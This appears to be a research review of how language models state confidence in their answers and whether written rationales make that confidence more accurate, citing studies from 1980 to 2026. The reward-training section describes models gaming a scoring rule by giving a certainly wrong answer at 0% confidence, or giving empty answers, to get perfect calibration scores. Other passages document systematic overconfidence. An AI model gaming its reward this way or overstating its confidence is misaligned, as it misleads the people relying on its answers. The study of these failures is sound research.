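# What makes a rationale for a stated confidence effective

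## Stated confidence, its rationale and the missing definition

Verbalized confidence is a language model's own statement, in a number or in words, of how likely its answer is to be correct. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, attach a figure like "85%" to an answer as readily as they write the answer. When asked, they also give reasons for their uncertainty, such as a doubtful step in a calculation, another possible answer or thin evidence. These reasons form the confidence rationale. Researchers have several good measures for the number, but they have not agreed on how to measure the reasons or on what the reasons must do to count as good.

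A program that receives a low confidence number can decline to answer, check the claim elsewhere, send the question to a stronger model or refer it to a human expert (Wang and Zhang, 2026, *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models*). The reasons behind the number matter mostly to people, who may want to know what to check before they rely on an answer.

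### Asking for a confidence

The simplest way to get a model's confidence is to ask for it. One prompt in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2023) is "Read the question, provide your answer, and your confidence in this answer." A longer version adds an instruction to analyze the question step by step first. Another shows the model a question and an answer it gave in a separate session, and asks it to reason briefly about how likely that answer is to be right. This version is based on the idea that people find mistakes in others' work more easily than in their own. Recent tests use similar wording with a stricter format. In *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026), each four-option question comes with a request for a letter and a probability from 0 to 100, where 25 means a pure guess.

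A language model computes a probability for every word it writes, but there are still two reasons to ask it how confident it is. Many commercial models do not expose those probabilities, and the probability of a word differs from the probability that a claim is true. Xiong and colleagues give the example "Chocolate milk comes from brown cows", in which every word follows naturally from the one before but the claim is false.

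Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans introduced verbalized confidence in 2022, in *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words*. They used fine-tuning, which here meant further training on questions with confidences attached. In 2023 Katherine Tian and colleagues, in *Just Ask for Calibration*, relied mainly on prompting, and found that models trained on human feedback could state better confidences than their word probabilities implied. Xiong and colleagues then tried a range of prompts on GPT-4 and four other models of the time. The models mostly stated confidences between 80% and 100%, usually in multiples of five, but were right much less often than that. All of these models are now obsolete, but the prompts and measures are still in use.

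### Measuring the number

Calibration is the agreement between stated confidence and the share of answers that are correct. If a model states 90% confidence on each of ten questions and gets six right, its accuracy is 60% and its calibration gap is 0.30.

When the stated figures vary, researchers sort the answers into groups of similar confidence, often ten bands of equal width. In each band they take the absolute difference between mean confidence and accuracy, and then they average these differences, weighting each band by its number of answers. The result is the expected calibration error, or ECE:

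ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |mean confidence in band b − accuracy in band b|

where n_b is the number of answers in the band and N the total. In the example all ten answers share one band, so the ECE is also 0.30.

The Brier score is the squared difference between the confidence and the outcome for each answer, averaged over all answers. The outcome is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Each of the six correct answers contributes (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01, and each of the four wrong ones contributes (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81. The total is 3.30, and the mean is 0.33.

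AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) depends only on how the stated confidences rank the answers. It is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer received a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as one half. Every answer in the example received 90%, so every comparison is a tie and the AUROC is 0.5, the same as guessing.

The three measures come apart as soon as the model states different numbers for the same ten answers:

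| Confidence stated | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% for all ten | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 60% for all ten | 0.00 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| 95% for the six right, 85% for the four wrong | 0.37 | 0.29 | 1.00 |

A model whose stated confidence is always 60% is perfectly calibrated, but that confidence doesn't help find the errors. A model whose stated confidence is either 95% or 85% perfectly separates right answers from wrong ones but has the worst ECE of the three. That ECE also depends on where the bands fall. With a single band from 80% to 100%, it would drop to 0.31 for the same model. ffrench-Constant and colleagues mention this sensitivity as a reason to put the Brier score first.

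The same split between ECE and AUROC appears in real results. Wang and Zhang asked GPT-5-mini to reason and then state a confidence. On CoQA, a set of conversational questions, its ECE was about 0.01 but its AUROC was only 0.68. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, its AUROC was much better, at 0.83, despite a much worse ECE of 0.12. The model answered nearly 96% of the CoQA questions correctly, so high confidence on almost every question was enough for good calibration there.

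The Brier score is also a proper scoring rule, meaning that forecasters get the best expected score by reporting what they believe. This makes it useful for training as well as testing. If the true chance of being right is q and the model states p, the expected score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The second term does not depend on p, and the first is smallest when p equals q. With q at 0.6, stating 90% gives an expected score of 0.09 + 0.24 = 0.33, as in the example, and stating 60% gives 0.24. Absolute error is not a proper scoring rule. With the same 60% chance of being right, the expected penalty would be 0.48 for stating 60% and 0.40 for stating 100%, so a model would score better by exaggerating its confidence.

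### How good the numbers are in 2026

Studies still usually find that models are overconfident, though less uniformly than in 2023. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026), a preregistered study of eleven models from the 2024–25 generation, found a mean stated confidence of 88%, while 79% of answers were correct. The models were overconfident mainly on hard questions and often underconfident on easy tests. To vary difficulty cleanly, the study had models guess a person's age at death and state the probability that the guess was within a given number of years, then compared their answers with the true probability from life tables. With the narrowest margin, the models stated an average of 34.2%, while the true probability was 9.6%.

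Newer models' stated confidence matches their accuracy closely on some tasks and poorly on others. Several groups have tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) found that when the model had to tell AI-made portraits from photographs, its mean confidence was within 0.1 percentage points of its accuracy. In the question-answering tests of *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), it stated about 98% confidence and was right about 82% of the time. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had the Ultra version pick open conjectures in geometric analysis that it expected to resolve. On the 87 that survived an audit, its mean stated probability was 0.617, but it resolved nine, a rate of 0.103. The ECE was 0.513 and the Brier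 score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by stating 50% every time. The AUROC was a respectable 0.714.

For this set, the model kept only problems it rated at 50% or above, and that kind of selection tends to favor overestimates. Even so, the results differ too widely across the three tasks for any single figure to describe how well calibrated a model is. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) tested models on spotting false statements and found that the dataset accounted for 58% of the variation in overconfidence and the model for 15%, which gives a rough idea of the proportions.

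The quality of stated confidence differs between models. On *ConfidenceBench*, 15 models from several generations had Brier scores from 0.103 to 0.367 (lower is better), and a human volunteer scored 0.105. Five models scored worse than 0.1875, the expected score for guessing at random and stating 25% confidence. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) reports that when models had to name the author of a text, Anthropic's Claude models stated less confidence than their accuracy warranted, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash stated 43% on average and was right 5% of the time. Most of this evidence comes from outside researchers. A survey of developers' technical reports in *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) found that the GPT-4 report was the last to include calibration curves.

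Models' stated confidence runs high partly for statistical reasons. Difficulty affects accuracy more directly than confidence, so as questions get harder, accuracy falls faster than confidence does. Michael and colleagues describe this as the simplest account of the same pattern in people, and it also predicts the underconfidence on easy questions. Other explanations concern training. Xiong and colleagues suggested that models imitate the way people talk about certainty. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) adds the effect of tuning models to be helpful. If either explanation is right, the stated figure partly reflects a learned way of talking, and the rationale given with it could too.

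### Two things called a rationale

Researchers use the word "rationale" for two kinds of text. One is reasoning that the model writes before it states a confidence. A language model chooses each word based on all the text so far, so this reasoning can change the number that follows. The other is an explanation written for a reader after the number. It may correctly describe how the model arrived at the number, but it cannot have helped to produce it.

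Ulmer and colleagues make a similar distinction for expressions of uncertainty in general. The words may communicate an estimate that a separate method has produced, or the model may make and communicate the estimate in a single step. The distinction also applies to rationales, though in practice the two kinds overlap. Many chatbots display a reasoning trace, the step-by-step text a model writes before its final answer, and a reader may mistake these working notes for an explanation.

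The reasoning a model uses to reach a confidence level and the rationale it gives the reader need different qualities. Suppose a nurse asks about a drug dose, and the model writes four hundred words on body weight, kidney function and interactions before settling on 70% confidence. Those notes may be repetitive and hard to follow but still useful, if 70% is a better estimate than the model would have given without them. The nurse is helped more by one sentence warning that the guideline changed recently and that the model may have the old dose. That warning would be useful even if the model should have said 55%.

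### The open question

After reviewing work in which step-by-step reasoning improved models' confidence scores, Wang, Ma and Liu (2025) wrote in *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* that "the characteristics of an effective rationale remain undefined". In the introduction, they write more narrowly that it is unclear what reasoning content is effective for estimating confidence. They regard their comparison of three ways of asking for confidence as a partial answer. In both passages, they mean the reasoning that precedes the number, and "effective" means that the number scores better. That is a sensible place to start, but it leaves out explanations written for a reader and judges the text by the score.

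ECE, Brier score and AUROC are poor tests of a rationale because they depend only on the stated confidences and the outcomes. Replacing every rationale in an experiment with unrelated text would leave all three scores unchanged, as long as the confidences and outcomes stayed the same.

A model's stated confidence can become more informative without a rationale. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Cacioli (2026) worked with Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google that stated near-maximum confidence on 97.7% of its answers. Its confidence barely separated right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.554, where 0.5 is chance. Cacioli had the model answer each of 2,000 trivia questions ten times, counted how often it was right, and trained it to state a confidence that matched the count. The planned experiment failed because it kept only questions whose most frequent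 answer was correct, which left almost no examples of low confidence to learn from. An exploratory rerun on all the questions raised the AUROC to 0.774 on new questions, although the model wrote no rationale. A control run with shuffled confidences scored 0.501. The trained model answered fewer questions correctly than before and stated almost nothing except 5% or 95%, so it is not an example of good calibration.

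Arithmetic from the conjecture study supports a similar point. A forecaster who knew only the overall success rate and stated 10.3% for each of the 87 problems would have had a Brier score of about 0.09, against the model's 0.351, without considering any particular conjecture. Yet some of the reasoning behind the model's inaccurate forecasts was good. Khaitan and colleagues report that when the model gave a high forecast, it had often identified mathematical structure that it later used in a full solution. In other cases it mistook a plausible reduction for a proof, as with a problem it rated at 90% that reduced to inequalities it could not prove. The model solved four of the 17 problems it rated at 75% or more, and five of the other 70. A mathematician could have used that ranking and the observations behind it to decide where to begin, but anyone who took the percentages literally would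 have expected about 54 solutions instead of nine.

### Three senses of "good"

Weather forecasters have faced a version of this problem, and Murphy (1993), in *What is a good forecast?*, separated three things that people mean when they call a forecast good. Consistency is how closely the forecast matches the forecaster's own judgment. Quality is how closely the forecast matches what then happens. Value is how much decision makers benefit from using it.

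A forecast's usefulness depends on more than its accuracy. *Forecast verification*, a reference site that meteorologists maintain, gives the example of predicting clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season, which is accurate but almost worthless. A computer model that predicts scattered thunderstorms in the right region but at the wrong spots scores badly by most standard measures, yet a forecaster preparing a public bulletin may still find it very useful. Even deliberate overforecasting can be justified. If unpredicted fog causes serious problems at an airport, frequent false alarms may be acceptable, although they would score very poorly under a rule based on squared errors, like the Brier score.

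Murphy was writing about forecasts. A rationale is a text about a forecast, so his scheme needs some stretching, but it sorts the candidate criteria for a good rationale fairly well:

| Criterion | What a test compares | Murphy's sense |
|---|---|---|
| Improving the number | Calibration and ranking with the rationale and without it | Quality |
| Weighing rival answers | The same scores, with and without a discussion of alternatives | Quality, for the most part |
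| Distributional coverage | The answers the rationale reports, and the answers the model gives when asked the same question many times | Consistency |
| Faithfulness of wording | How decisive the text sounds, and how confident the model is by an independent measure | Consistency |
| Causal faithfulness | The reasons stated, and the reasons that produced the confidence | Consistency, loosely |
| Helping a reader | People's decisions with the rationale and without it | Value |

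Two of these are hard to classify. Weighing rival answers is a feature of the text, and it belongs under quality only to the extent that it improves the stated confidence. If the model would have given those answers on another attempt, mentioning them is also a matter of consistency. Murphy's definition does not cover causal faithfulness, because a forecaster can report a judgment honestly and still be mistaken about how they reached it.

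Meteorologists found consistency hard to check, and Brooks and Doswell (1996) wrote in a study of forecast verification that they could not say anything about it. Language models are easier to check in one respect, because researchers can ask a model the same question a hundred times or examine the numbers inside the network as it answers. Cacioli examined these internal numbers in Gemma before any training. A simple statistical classifier used them to separate right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of up to 0.837, compared with 0.554 for the stated confidence. The model therefore carried information about its own errors that its stated confidence did not express. It is unclear whether the classifier's reading counts as the model's belief. The frequency of an answer over many attempts is no safer a stand-in, because a model can give the same wrong answer every time.

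The three senses also affect one another. Murphy showed by example that consistency directly affects both quality and value. He added that the relation between quality and value is nonlinear and may not always be positive, so a forecast can improve on some measure of quality but become less useful. A rationale could have a similar effect if it made a model's confidence slightly more accurate but left a reader less able to see what to check.

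Quality is by far the easiest of the three to measure, because it takes only a list of stated confidences and an answer key. A test of value needs people with decisions to make, and a test of consistency needs an independent measure of the model's internal confidence.

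## Whether reasoning about uncertainty improves the number

The simplest criterion for an effective rationale is that the confidence stated after it is more accurate than one stated without it. The obvious test is to compare the accuracy of a model's stated confidences with and without a rationale. But asking for a rationale usually changes other things too, so the comparison is easily confounded.

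### What a fair test needs

Writing a rationale may change a model's answers. Suppose a model states 90% confidence on every question and gets 60 of 100 right. If it reasons first, it gets 75 right and still states 90% every time. Its expected calibration error (ECE) falls from 0.30 to 0.15 only because more of its answers are correct. A fair test therefore scores the same answers with and without the rationale. Researchers can arrange this by having the model write about its uncertainty only after it has answered. A rougher method is to use questions on which reasoning barely affects accuracy.

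The rationale also makes the response longer. A language model does a similar amount of computation for each token (a word or a piece of one), so two hundred extra tokens add computation before the number, whatever they contain. Wrong answers also tend to follow longer reasoning, so length itself is a clue to whether the answer is right. A fair test would compare the rationale with an equally long text that has no bearing on the question. Researchers use such replacement tests to find out whether the stated reasons produced the confidence, but the most direct test of accuracy with and without a rationale lacks this control.

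### A reward for calibration

That test comes from a study of reinforcement learning, in which a model writes many responses and training makes the higher-scoring kinds more likely. The usual score is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lucky guess earns as much as a well-founded answer, so nothing in this reward discourages overconfidence. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtracted the squared error of the stated confidence:

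reward = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence. A right answer at 90% earns 0.99, a wrong answer at 90% loses 0.81, and a wrong answer at 10% loses only 0.01.

Damani and colleagues prove that a model maximizes its expected reward by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating its true chance of being right. If an answer has a chance p of being right and the model states p, the expected squared error is p(1 − p). The expected reward is then p − p(1 − p) = p², which rises steadily from p = 0 to p = 1. A model could avoid any penalty by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and stating 0%, but its reward would be 0, compared with an expected 0.36 for an answer with a 60% chance of being right.

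The proof depends on the squared error having an upper limit. The logarithmic score is also a proper scoring rule, but its penalty, −ln(q) for a right answer and −ln(1 − q) for a wrong one, has no limit. With that penalty in the reward, an honest attempt with a 60% chance of success has an expected reward of about −0.07, while a deliberately wrong answer can get 0. Honest attempts have a higher expected reward only when the chance of success is above about 65%.

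In general, the penalty for a right answer minus the penalty for a wrong answer at the same stated confidence q must never exceed the points for being right. For squared error, this difference is (1 − q)² − q² = 1 − 2q, which is at most 1. For the logarithmic score, it is ln((1 − q)/q), which grows without limit as q approaches 0, so no fixed number of points is always enough.

The loophole appeared in a toy task where the model saw up to five draws from an unknown distribution over five options and had to predict the next one. It could also answer −1, which was always wrong. After training with the logarithmic reward, it answered −1 with 0% confidence nearly every time, so its ECE and Brier score were both a perfect 0.00 while its accuracy was zero. After training with the squared-error reward, it was right 34.4% of the time and had an ECE of 0.02. On HotpotQA, the logarithmic reward caused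 no such collapse and lowered accuracy by less than three points. A reward for calibration alone, adapted from earlier methods such as SaySelf, did cause a collapse on HotpotQA, and the model gave empty or trivial answers with 0% confidence.

### What the written analysis added

For the main experiment, Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, two-thirds of which were missing one or both of the paragraphs needed for the answer. Each response contained reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong with it, and a confidence, in that order. Because the analysis came after the answer, it could affect only the confidence. They tested both this model and one trained on correctness alone, with and without the analysis.

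| Reward in training | Written analysis | Accuracy | Tokens | ECE | Brier score | ECE on six other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness and calibration | Yes | 62.1% | 249 | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Correctness and calibration | No | 61.7% | 113 | 0.09 | 0.23 | 0.26 |
| Correctness only | Yes | 62.3% | 224 | 0.34 | 0.35 | 0.39 |
| Correctness only | No | 63.0% | 92 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.46 |

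Rewarding calibration reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) far more than adding an analysis did. The reward alone cut the ECE from 0.37 to 0.09, while the analysis alone cut it only to 0.34. The gap was smaller on the six datasets not used in training, where the reward lowered the ECE by 0.20 and the analysis lowered it by 0.07.

Accuracy hardly differs between the four rows, so the comparison comes close to scoring the same answers. However, the analysis more than doubles the number of tokens. The model with the calibration reward wrote an analysis every time in training, so leaving it out put the model in an unfamiliar format, which could exaggerate the value of the analysis. On the other hand, practice in writing analyses may have taught the model something that it kept when it stopped writing them. Separating these effects would require a model trained with the calibration reward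 but never asked for an analysis.

ECE also overstates the benefit of the reward. A model that always stated 62% confidence on HotpotQA would have an ECE of zero and a Brier score of about 0.24. The score of 0.23 without the analysis is barely better than that, and the score of 0.21 with it is modestly better. The reward clearly stopped the model from generally overstating its confidence. The analysis may have contributed more to the harder task of telling right answers from wrong ones, but the differences are small and the ablation includes no AUROC figures to settle this.

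Damani and colleagues also tested whether the analyses themselves contained useful information. They removed the stated confidence from the model's responses and trained classifiers to predict from the remaining text whether the answer was right. Small classifiers did better with responses that included an analysis than with responses from the correctness-only model, which had none. With a classifier of 7 billion parameters, the advantage disappeared. A capable enough classifier could apparently get the same information from the solution, so the analysis mainly made that information easier to find.

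The particular analysis seems to have little effect on the confidence once the answer is fixed. When the model wrote several analyses of one answer, the confidences were usually close together, and averaging them improved the Brier score only modestly. In mathematics, the analyses were generic and rarely mentioned specific steps. Damani and colleagues therefore fine-tuned the model on 500 analyses by DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model, before reinforcement learning. AUROC rose from 0.67 to 0.78 and ECE fell from 0.10 to 0.08, but accuracy on other subjects dropped from 50.9% to 43.8%, largely because the model had learned to put arbitrary numbers in the answer field. This is the study's closest test of whether specific reasons are better than vague ones, though the extra fine-tuning may account for some of the improvement in AUROC and ECE.

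### Which parts of the reasoning help

Reasoning about the question may improve the number more than a separate passage about confidence does. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared six reasoning models, which write long traces before answering, with ordinary versions of the same models. In 33 of 36 comparisons, the reasoning model did better on all three of ECE, Brier score and AUROC. Better answers do not fully explain this. On NonambigQA, a set of factual questions, one reasoning model was 7 points less accurate than its ordinary counterpart but had a lower ECE (0.209 against 0.246) and a higher AUROC (0.721 against 0.643).

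To find out what helped, researchers removed parts of the reasoning traces of one model, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, and had it state its answer and confidence again. They used GPT-4.1 for the finer edits. Accuracy stayed almost constant except when they removed the whole trace, which lowered it by about three points.

| Removed from the trace | TriviaQA ECE | TriviaQA AUROC | NonambigQA ECE | NonambigQA AUROC |
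|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.042 | 0.782 | 0.195 | 0.749 |
| Reasoning about its own confidence | 0.063 | 0.763 | 0.187 | 0.718 |
| Hedges such as "maybe" | 0.109 | 0.837 | 0.262 | 0.784 |
| Alternatives, checks and changes of course | 0.161 | 0.734 | 0.341 | 0.728 |
| The whole trace | 0.150 | 0.689 | 0.359 | 0.618 |

Removing the passage in which the model assessed its own confidence, which most people would call the rationale, made little difference. Removing alternatives, checks and changes of course raised the ECE most, to about the level with no trace at all. That edit also shortened the trace and made it a one-sided case for the chosen answer, so it is unclear which of these changes mattered. Removing hedges made the model more overconfident but better at ranking its answers. On TriviaQA, it then stated either 95% or 65% almost every time, and the answers at 95% were generally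 right.

Yoon and colleagues also cut the reasoning off at eleven evenly spaced points, from before its first word to its end, and asked for an answer and a confidence at each. Calibration generally improved as the trace went on for the reasoning models but not for the ordinary models, whose Brier scores on NonambigQA were best before any reasoning. Appending "Wait," to a finished trace to make the model continue did not reliably help. Showing ordinary models three examples of exploratory reasoning did help, and cut one model's ECE on TriviaQA from 0.150 to 0.029.

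Podolak and Verma (2025) had more success with forced reasoning in *Read Your Own Mind*. DeepSeek R1-32B was regularly overconfident when it answered first and then stated a confidence. Forcing it to reason at length before answering made its stated confidence much more informative, even on simple factual questions. Across 270 questions from five datasets, the reliability of that confidence approached that of semantic entropy, a measure of how widely a model's answers vary in meaning over many attempts. This result is compatible with the failure of "Wait," because Podolak and Verma compared long reasoning with none, while Yoon and colleagues extended traces that were already complete.

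Podolak and Verma then gave R1's reasoning traces to a separate model, which had to judge the confidence from the text alone. Its judgments were about as reliable as R1's own, so the useful information was in the text. They suggest that the final percentage mostly summarizes how many different possibilities came up in the trace. The second model could also have relied on something cruder, such as the trace's length.

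### Length as a rival explanation

The length of a reasoning trace is about as good a signal of correctness as stated confidence. Devic, Peale and colleagues (2025), in *Trace Length is a Simple Uncertainty Signal in Reasoning Models*, ranked the answers of six reasoning models by trace length, treating the shortest as the most confident. Averaged over ten datasets, the AUROC of this ranking was within about 0.03 of that of stated confidence. The two signals seem to carry partly different information, because putting them on a common scale and adding them gave the best result in 110 of 120 tests on the larger models.

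Longer reasoning predicted errors even among questions of similar difficulty, so the pattern isn't only due to harder questions needing more reasoning. It also persisted when Devic and colleagues removed a training bias that could produce it. A common reinforcement learning algorithm favors long wrong answers because it spreads the penalty for a wrong answer over all its tokens. They trained a model with a version that lacks this bias, and its traces on TriviaQA still averaged 1,314 characters for wrong answers, compared with 1,003 for right ones.

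Much of the signal comes from words such as "maybe" and "alternatively", which mark points where the text could have gone several ways. For one model, counting a single such word gave an average AUROC of 0.724, against 0.728 for length. The first figure is somewhat inflated because the best word was chosen for each dataset after the fact. Still, counting words can do about as well as the model's own stated confidence, which weakens any claim that a good number reflects good reasons.

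Devic and colleagues found trace length to be a useful confidence signal only after a model had trained for reasoning, but *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) reports that on a set of competition mathematics problems, length had a mean AUROC of 0.872 for reasoning models and 0.878 for others. When the researchers fitted the signal on one benchmark and applied it to another, the AUROC fell by 0.079 to 0.220. In *U-Space* (2026), the median wrong trace was 1.33 to 4.79 times as long as the median right one, depending on the benchmark, but the lengths overlapped too much to judge a single answer by its length.

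Some evidence links a trace's wording to its correctness even after controlling for length. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) reports that hedges were denser in wrong traces than in right ones of similar length on abstract puzzles, but finds no clear difference on another task. *SELFDOUBT* proposes a measure that depends more on content, the ratio of expressed doubts to explicit checks. Two equally long traces full of doubts would score differently if the model checked those doubts in one and left them open in the other.

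### More reasoning, more confidence

Longer reasoning can also make a model surer of a wrong answer. In *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini, both since superseded, at low, medium and high reasoning effort. On average, accuracy and calibration both improved with effort. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, accuracy rose by 10.8% and expected calibration error (ECE) fell by 5.5%. On SimpleQA, a set of questions about obscure facts, accuracy rose only slightly and ECE got worse. Calibration improved where accuracy rose substantially, so higher accuracy may explain much of the average calibration gain, and a fair test has to rule this out.

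The models got some questions wrong at every effort level. On these questions, the ECE equals the mean stated confidence because accuracy is zero. It was 7 points higher at high effort than at low effort for o3-mini, and 2 points higher for Claude, so more reasoning made the models more confident in answers that were still wrong. These questions cannot show whether confidence in right answers rose by more.

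In another experiment, a fresh copy of the model read the trace and gave a new confidence without changing the answer, which meets the same-answers condition. Asking it neutrally to think about the uncertainty made average ECE slightly worse, while asking it to find flaws improved it. Calibration improved for DeepSeek R1 and o3-mini, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best calibrated model at the start, became more overconfident. Asking for flaws may just lower every confidence, which improves the ECE of any overconfident model. Mei and colleagues measured average and worst-case calibration error, not whether confidence fell further for wrong answers than for right ones.

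### Confidence before and after thinking

Asking a model for its confidence both before and after it reasons, within the same response, shows more clearly what the reasoning adds. Before reasoning, the model can at best estimate its chance of solving the problem, so if it succeeds in six of ten attempts, the ideal confidence is 60% for all ten. After answering, it could in principle state 100% for the six correct attempts and 0% for the four incorrect ones.

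*CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) trained two models, with 7 and 30 billion parameters, to state their confidence twice, once early and once late. The reward compared the early confidence with the model's success rate over 32 attempts at the problem, and the late confidence with whether its answer on that attempt was right. All the training questions were in math. The table shows how much higher mean confidence was in right answers than in wrong ones, calculated from the paper's results.

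| Test set | 7B, before thinking | 7B, after answering | 30B, before thinking | 30B, after answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.16 | 0.29 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| GPQA | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.14 |
| TriviaQA | 0.13 | 0.27 | 0.01 | 0.27 |
| SimpleQA | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.00 | 0.09 |

The gap widened in all eight cases. One of the mathematics problems shows how this can happen. One person has the flu, and after two rounds of infection 196 people have had it. The task is to find how many people each carrier infects per round. The correct equation is (1 + x)² = 196, so x is 13. The model wrote 1 + x + x² = 196, found no whole-number solution, tried 13 and 14 without success, and answered 14. Its confidence fell from 80% before thinking to 30% afterwards. A confidence stated before thinking cannot reflect evidence like this failed check.

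The table probably overstates how much thinking helps the larger model, because that model's early confidence was poor. Its early confidence averaged about 88% on SimpleQA, where it then got 5% of the answers right. The model also states its late confidence after both the trace and the answer, and seeing the answer may help by itself.

A comparison between two simpler training methods isolates the effect of timing better. Both reward the model for stating a confidence close to its success rate on the question, but in one the model states it before thinking and in the other after answering. For the 7B model on mathematics, AUROC was 0.681 before thinking and 0.793 after answering. For the 30B model it was 0.508 and 0.787, though that model's early confidence had collapsed to nearly the same value for every question. ECE was slightly better before thinking, at 0.070 against 0.079 for the 7B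 model and 0.023 against 0.039 for the 30B model. Thinking first helped the models tell right answers from wrong ones but did not improve average calibration, so measuring ECE alone would have missed the benefit.

The reward also affected calibration. Finlay and colleagues kept the response format but swapped the two targets, so that the early confidence had to match the individual answer and the late one the success rate. The 7B model's ECE on SimpleQA was then 0.529 rather than 0.296, and the 30B model's on GPQA was 0.143 rather than 0.025. On mathematics, the 7B model did slightly better with the targets swapped (0.024 against 0.028), so matched targets helped most clearly on unfamiliar material.

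Even with a suitable reward, a model may rarely state low confidence. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) found that three open models stated confidence below 50% in fewer than one response in twenty, and that confidence clustered at a few high values even for wrong answers. Reinforcement learning can only reward values the model tries, and they prove that the training signal for a value shrinks in proportion to how often the model states it. If a model states 30% once in a hundred attempts, training reinforces that choice only weakly, even if it scores well.

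While Qwen3-8B was being trained with the reward from Damani and colleagues, its expected calibration error (ECE) fell but its AUROC did not rise. On eight mathematics benchmarks, the finished model's confidence still separated correct from incorrect answers better than the original's, with an AUROC of 0.824 against 0.719. But its confidence responded weakly to difficulty. Between an easier benchmark and a harder one, accuracy dropped by 39.1% and mean confidence by 9.7%.

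Their remedy is to fine-tune the model on its own responses before the reinforcement learning. They replaced the confidence stated in each response with the average of the success rate over 50 attempts at the question and a 1 or 0 for whether that response was right. They also balanced the examples so that every confidence value was equally common. After the same reinforcement learning, ECE was 0.086 instead of 0.145 on mathematics and 0.182 instead of 0.312 on other subjects, and AUROC improved on both. The new examples changed the stated confidence but kept the model's own reasoning, which suggests that an inaccurate confidence can follow usable reasoning.

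## Reasons against the answer and rival answers

When researchers removed the alternatives, checks and changes of approach from a model's reasoning trace, the model's calibration got much worse. This suggests a second criterion, that a good rationale weighs the reasons against the chosen answer. It may give evidence that the answer is wrong, such as a date that doesn't fit, or name a rival answer that could be right. These are nearly the same when there are only two options, but on an open question a model can have reason to doubt its answer without having a better one. Psychologists tested this idea on people long before anyone tested it on language models.

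### One reason against

Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *Reasons for Confidence*, suspected that people are overconfident because they look for evidence for their chosen answer and neglect evidence against it. They gave 73 volunteers two-option general-knowledge questions, such as whether the Sabines were part of ancient India or ancient Rome. Each volunteer answered ten questions by choosing an option and stating a probability from 50% to 100% that it was right. For ten more questions, they first wrote down every reason they could find for and against each option, and rated each reason's strength from 1 to 7.

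In a second experiment, 200 volunteers chose an answer, wrote one or two reasons, and then stated a probability. One group gave the best reason supporting their choice, another gave the best reason contradicting it, and a third gave one of each. The table compares each group's results without and with reasons. Its last column is a squared counterpart of expected calibration error (ECE), so the values are small.

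| Reasons requested | Correct answers | Mean confidence | Overconfidence, in points | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All, for and against both options | 62.9% → 66.9% | 72.0% → 69.7% | 9.1 → 2.8 | 0.022 → 0.005 |
| One supporting the choice | 62.4% → 62.2% | 72.2% → 71.6% | 9.8 → 9.4 | 0.020 → 0.018 |
| One contradicting the choice | 63.8% → 65.3% | 71.3% → 70.4% | 7.4 → 5.2 | 0.015 → 0.009 |
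| One of each | 64.5% → 64.6% | 71.2% → 70.3% | 6.7 → 5.7 | 0.012 → 0.006 |

Writing a supporting reason made almost no difference to calibration, presumably because people think of one anyway. Writing a contradicting reason improved it, although people found this hard. Eleven of the 66 people asked for contradicting reasons wrote mostly supporting ones, and Koriat and colleagues left them out of the main analysis.

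The first experiment has the largest effect, but it doesn't compare confidence in the same answers. The volunteers wrote their reasons before choosing, and more of their choices were right. Overconfidence fell by 6.3 points, of which 4.0 came from better answers and only 2.3 from lower confidence. The second experiment is closer to a fair test because people chose first, though a few changed their minds. In that experiment, a contradicting reason reduced overconfidence by only about two points.

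Koriat and colleagues expected that writing one supporting and one contradicting reason would also improve calibration. They concluded that it did not, because the improvement was not statistically significant. But calibration error fell by 0.006 in that group, the same amount as in the group that wrote only a contradicting reason, so the evidence for a difference between the groups is weaker than their conclusion suggests. Some other evidence does support a difference. Another 44 people wrote one reason for each option before choosing, and their calibration did not improve. Koriat and colleagues also noticed that when people wrote both kinds of reason, the contradicting one often only qualified the supporting one.

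The volunteers' ratings of their own reasons complicate the explanation. In the first experiment, the strength of the first reason for the chosen answer correlated 0.66 with stated confidence. The correlation was −0.02 for the first reason against the chosen answer and 0.00 for the first reason in favor of the other option. A strong objection therefore lowered confidence no more than a weak one. Koriat and colleagues suggest that having to write objections made people less confident overall, while they still set their confidence on each question by the evidence for the answer they chose.

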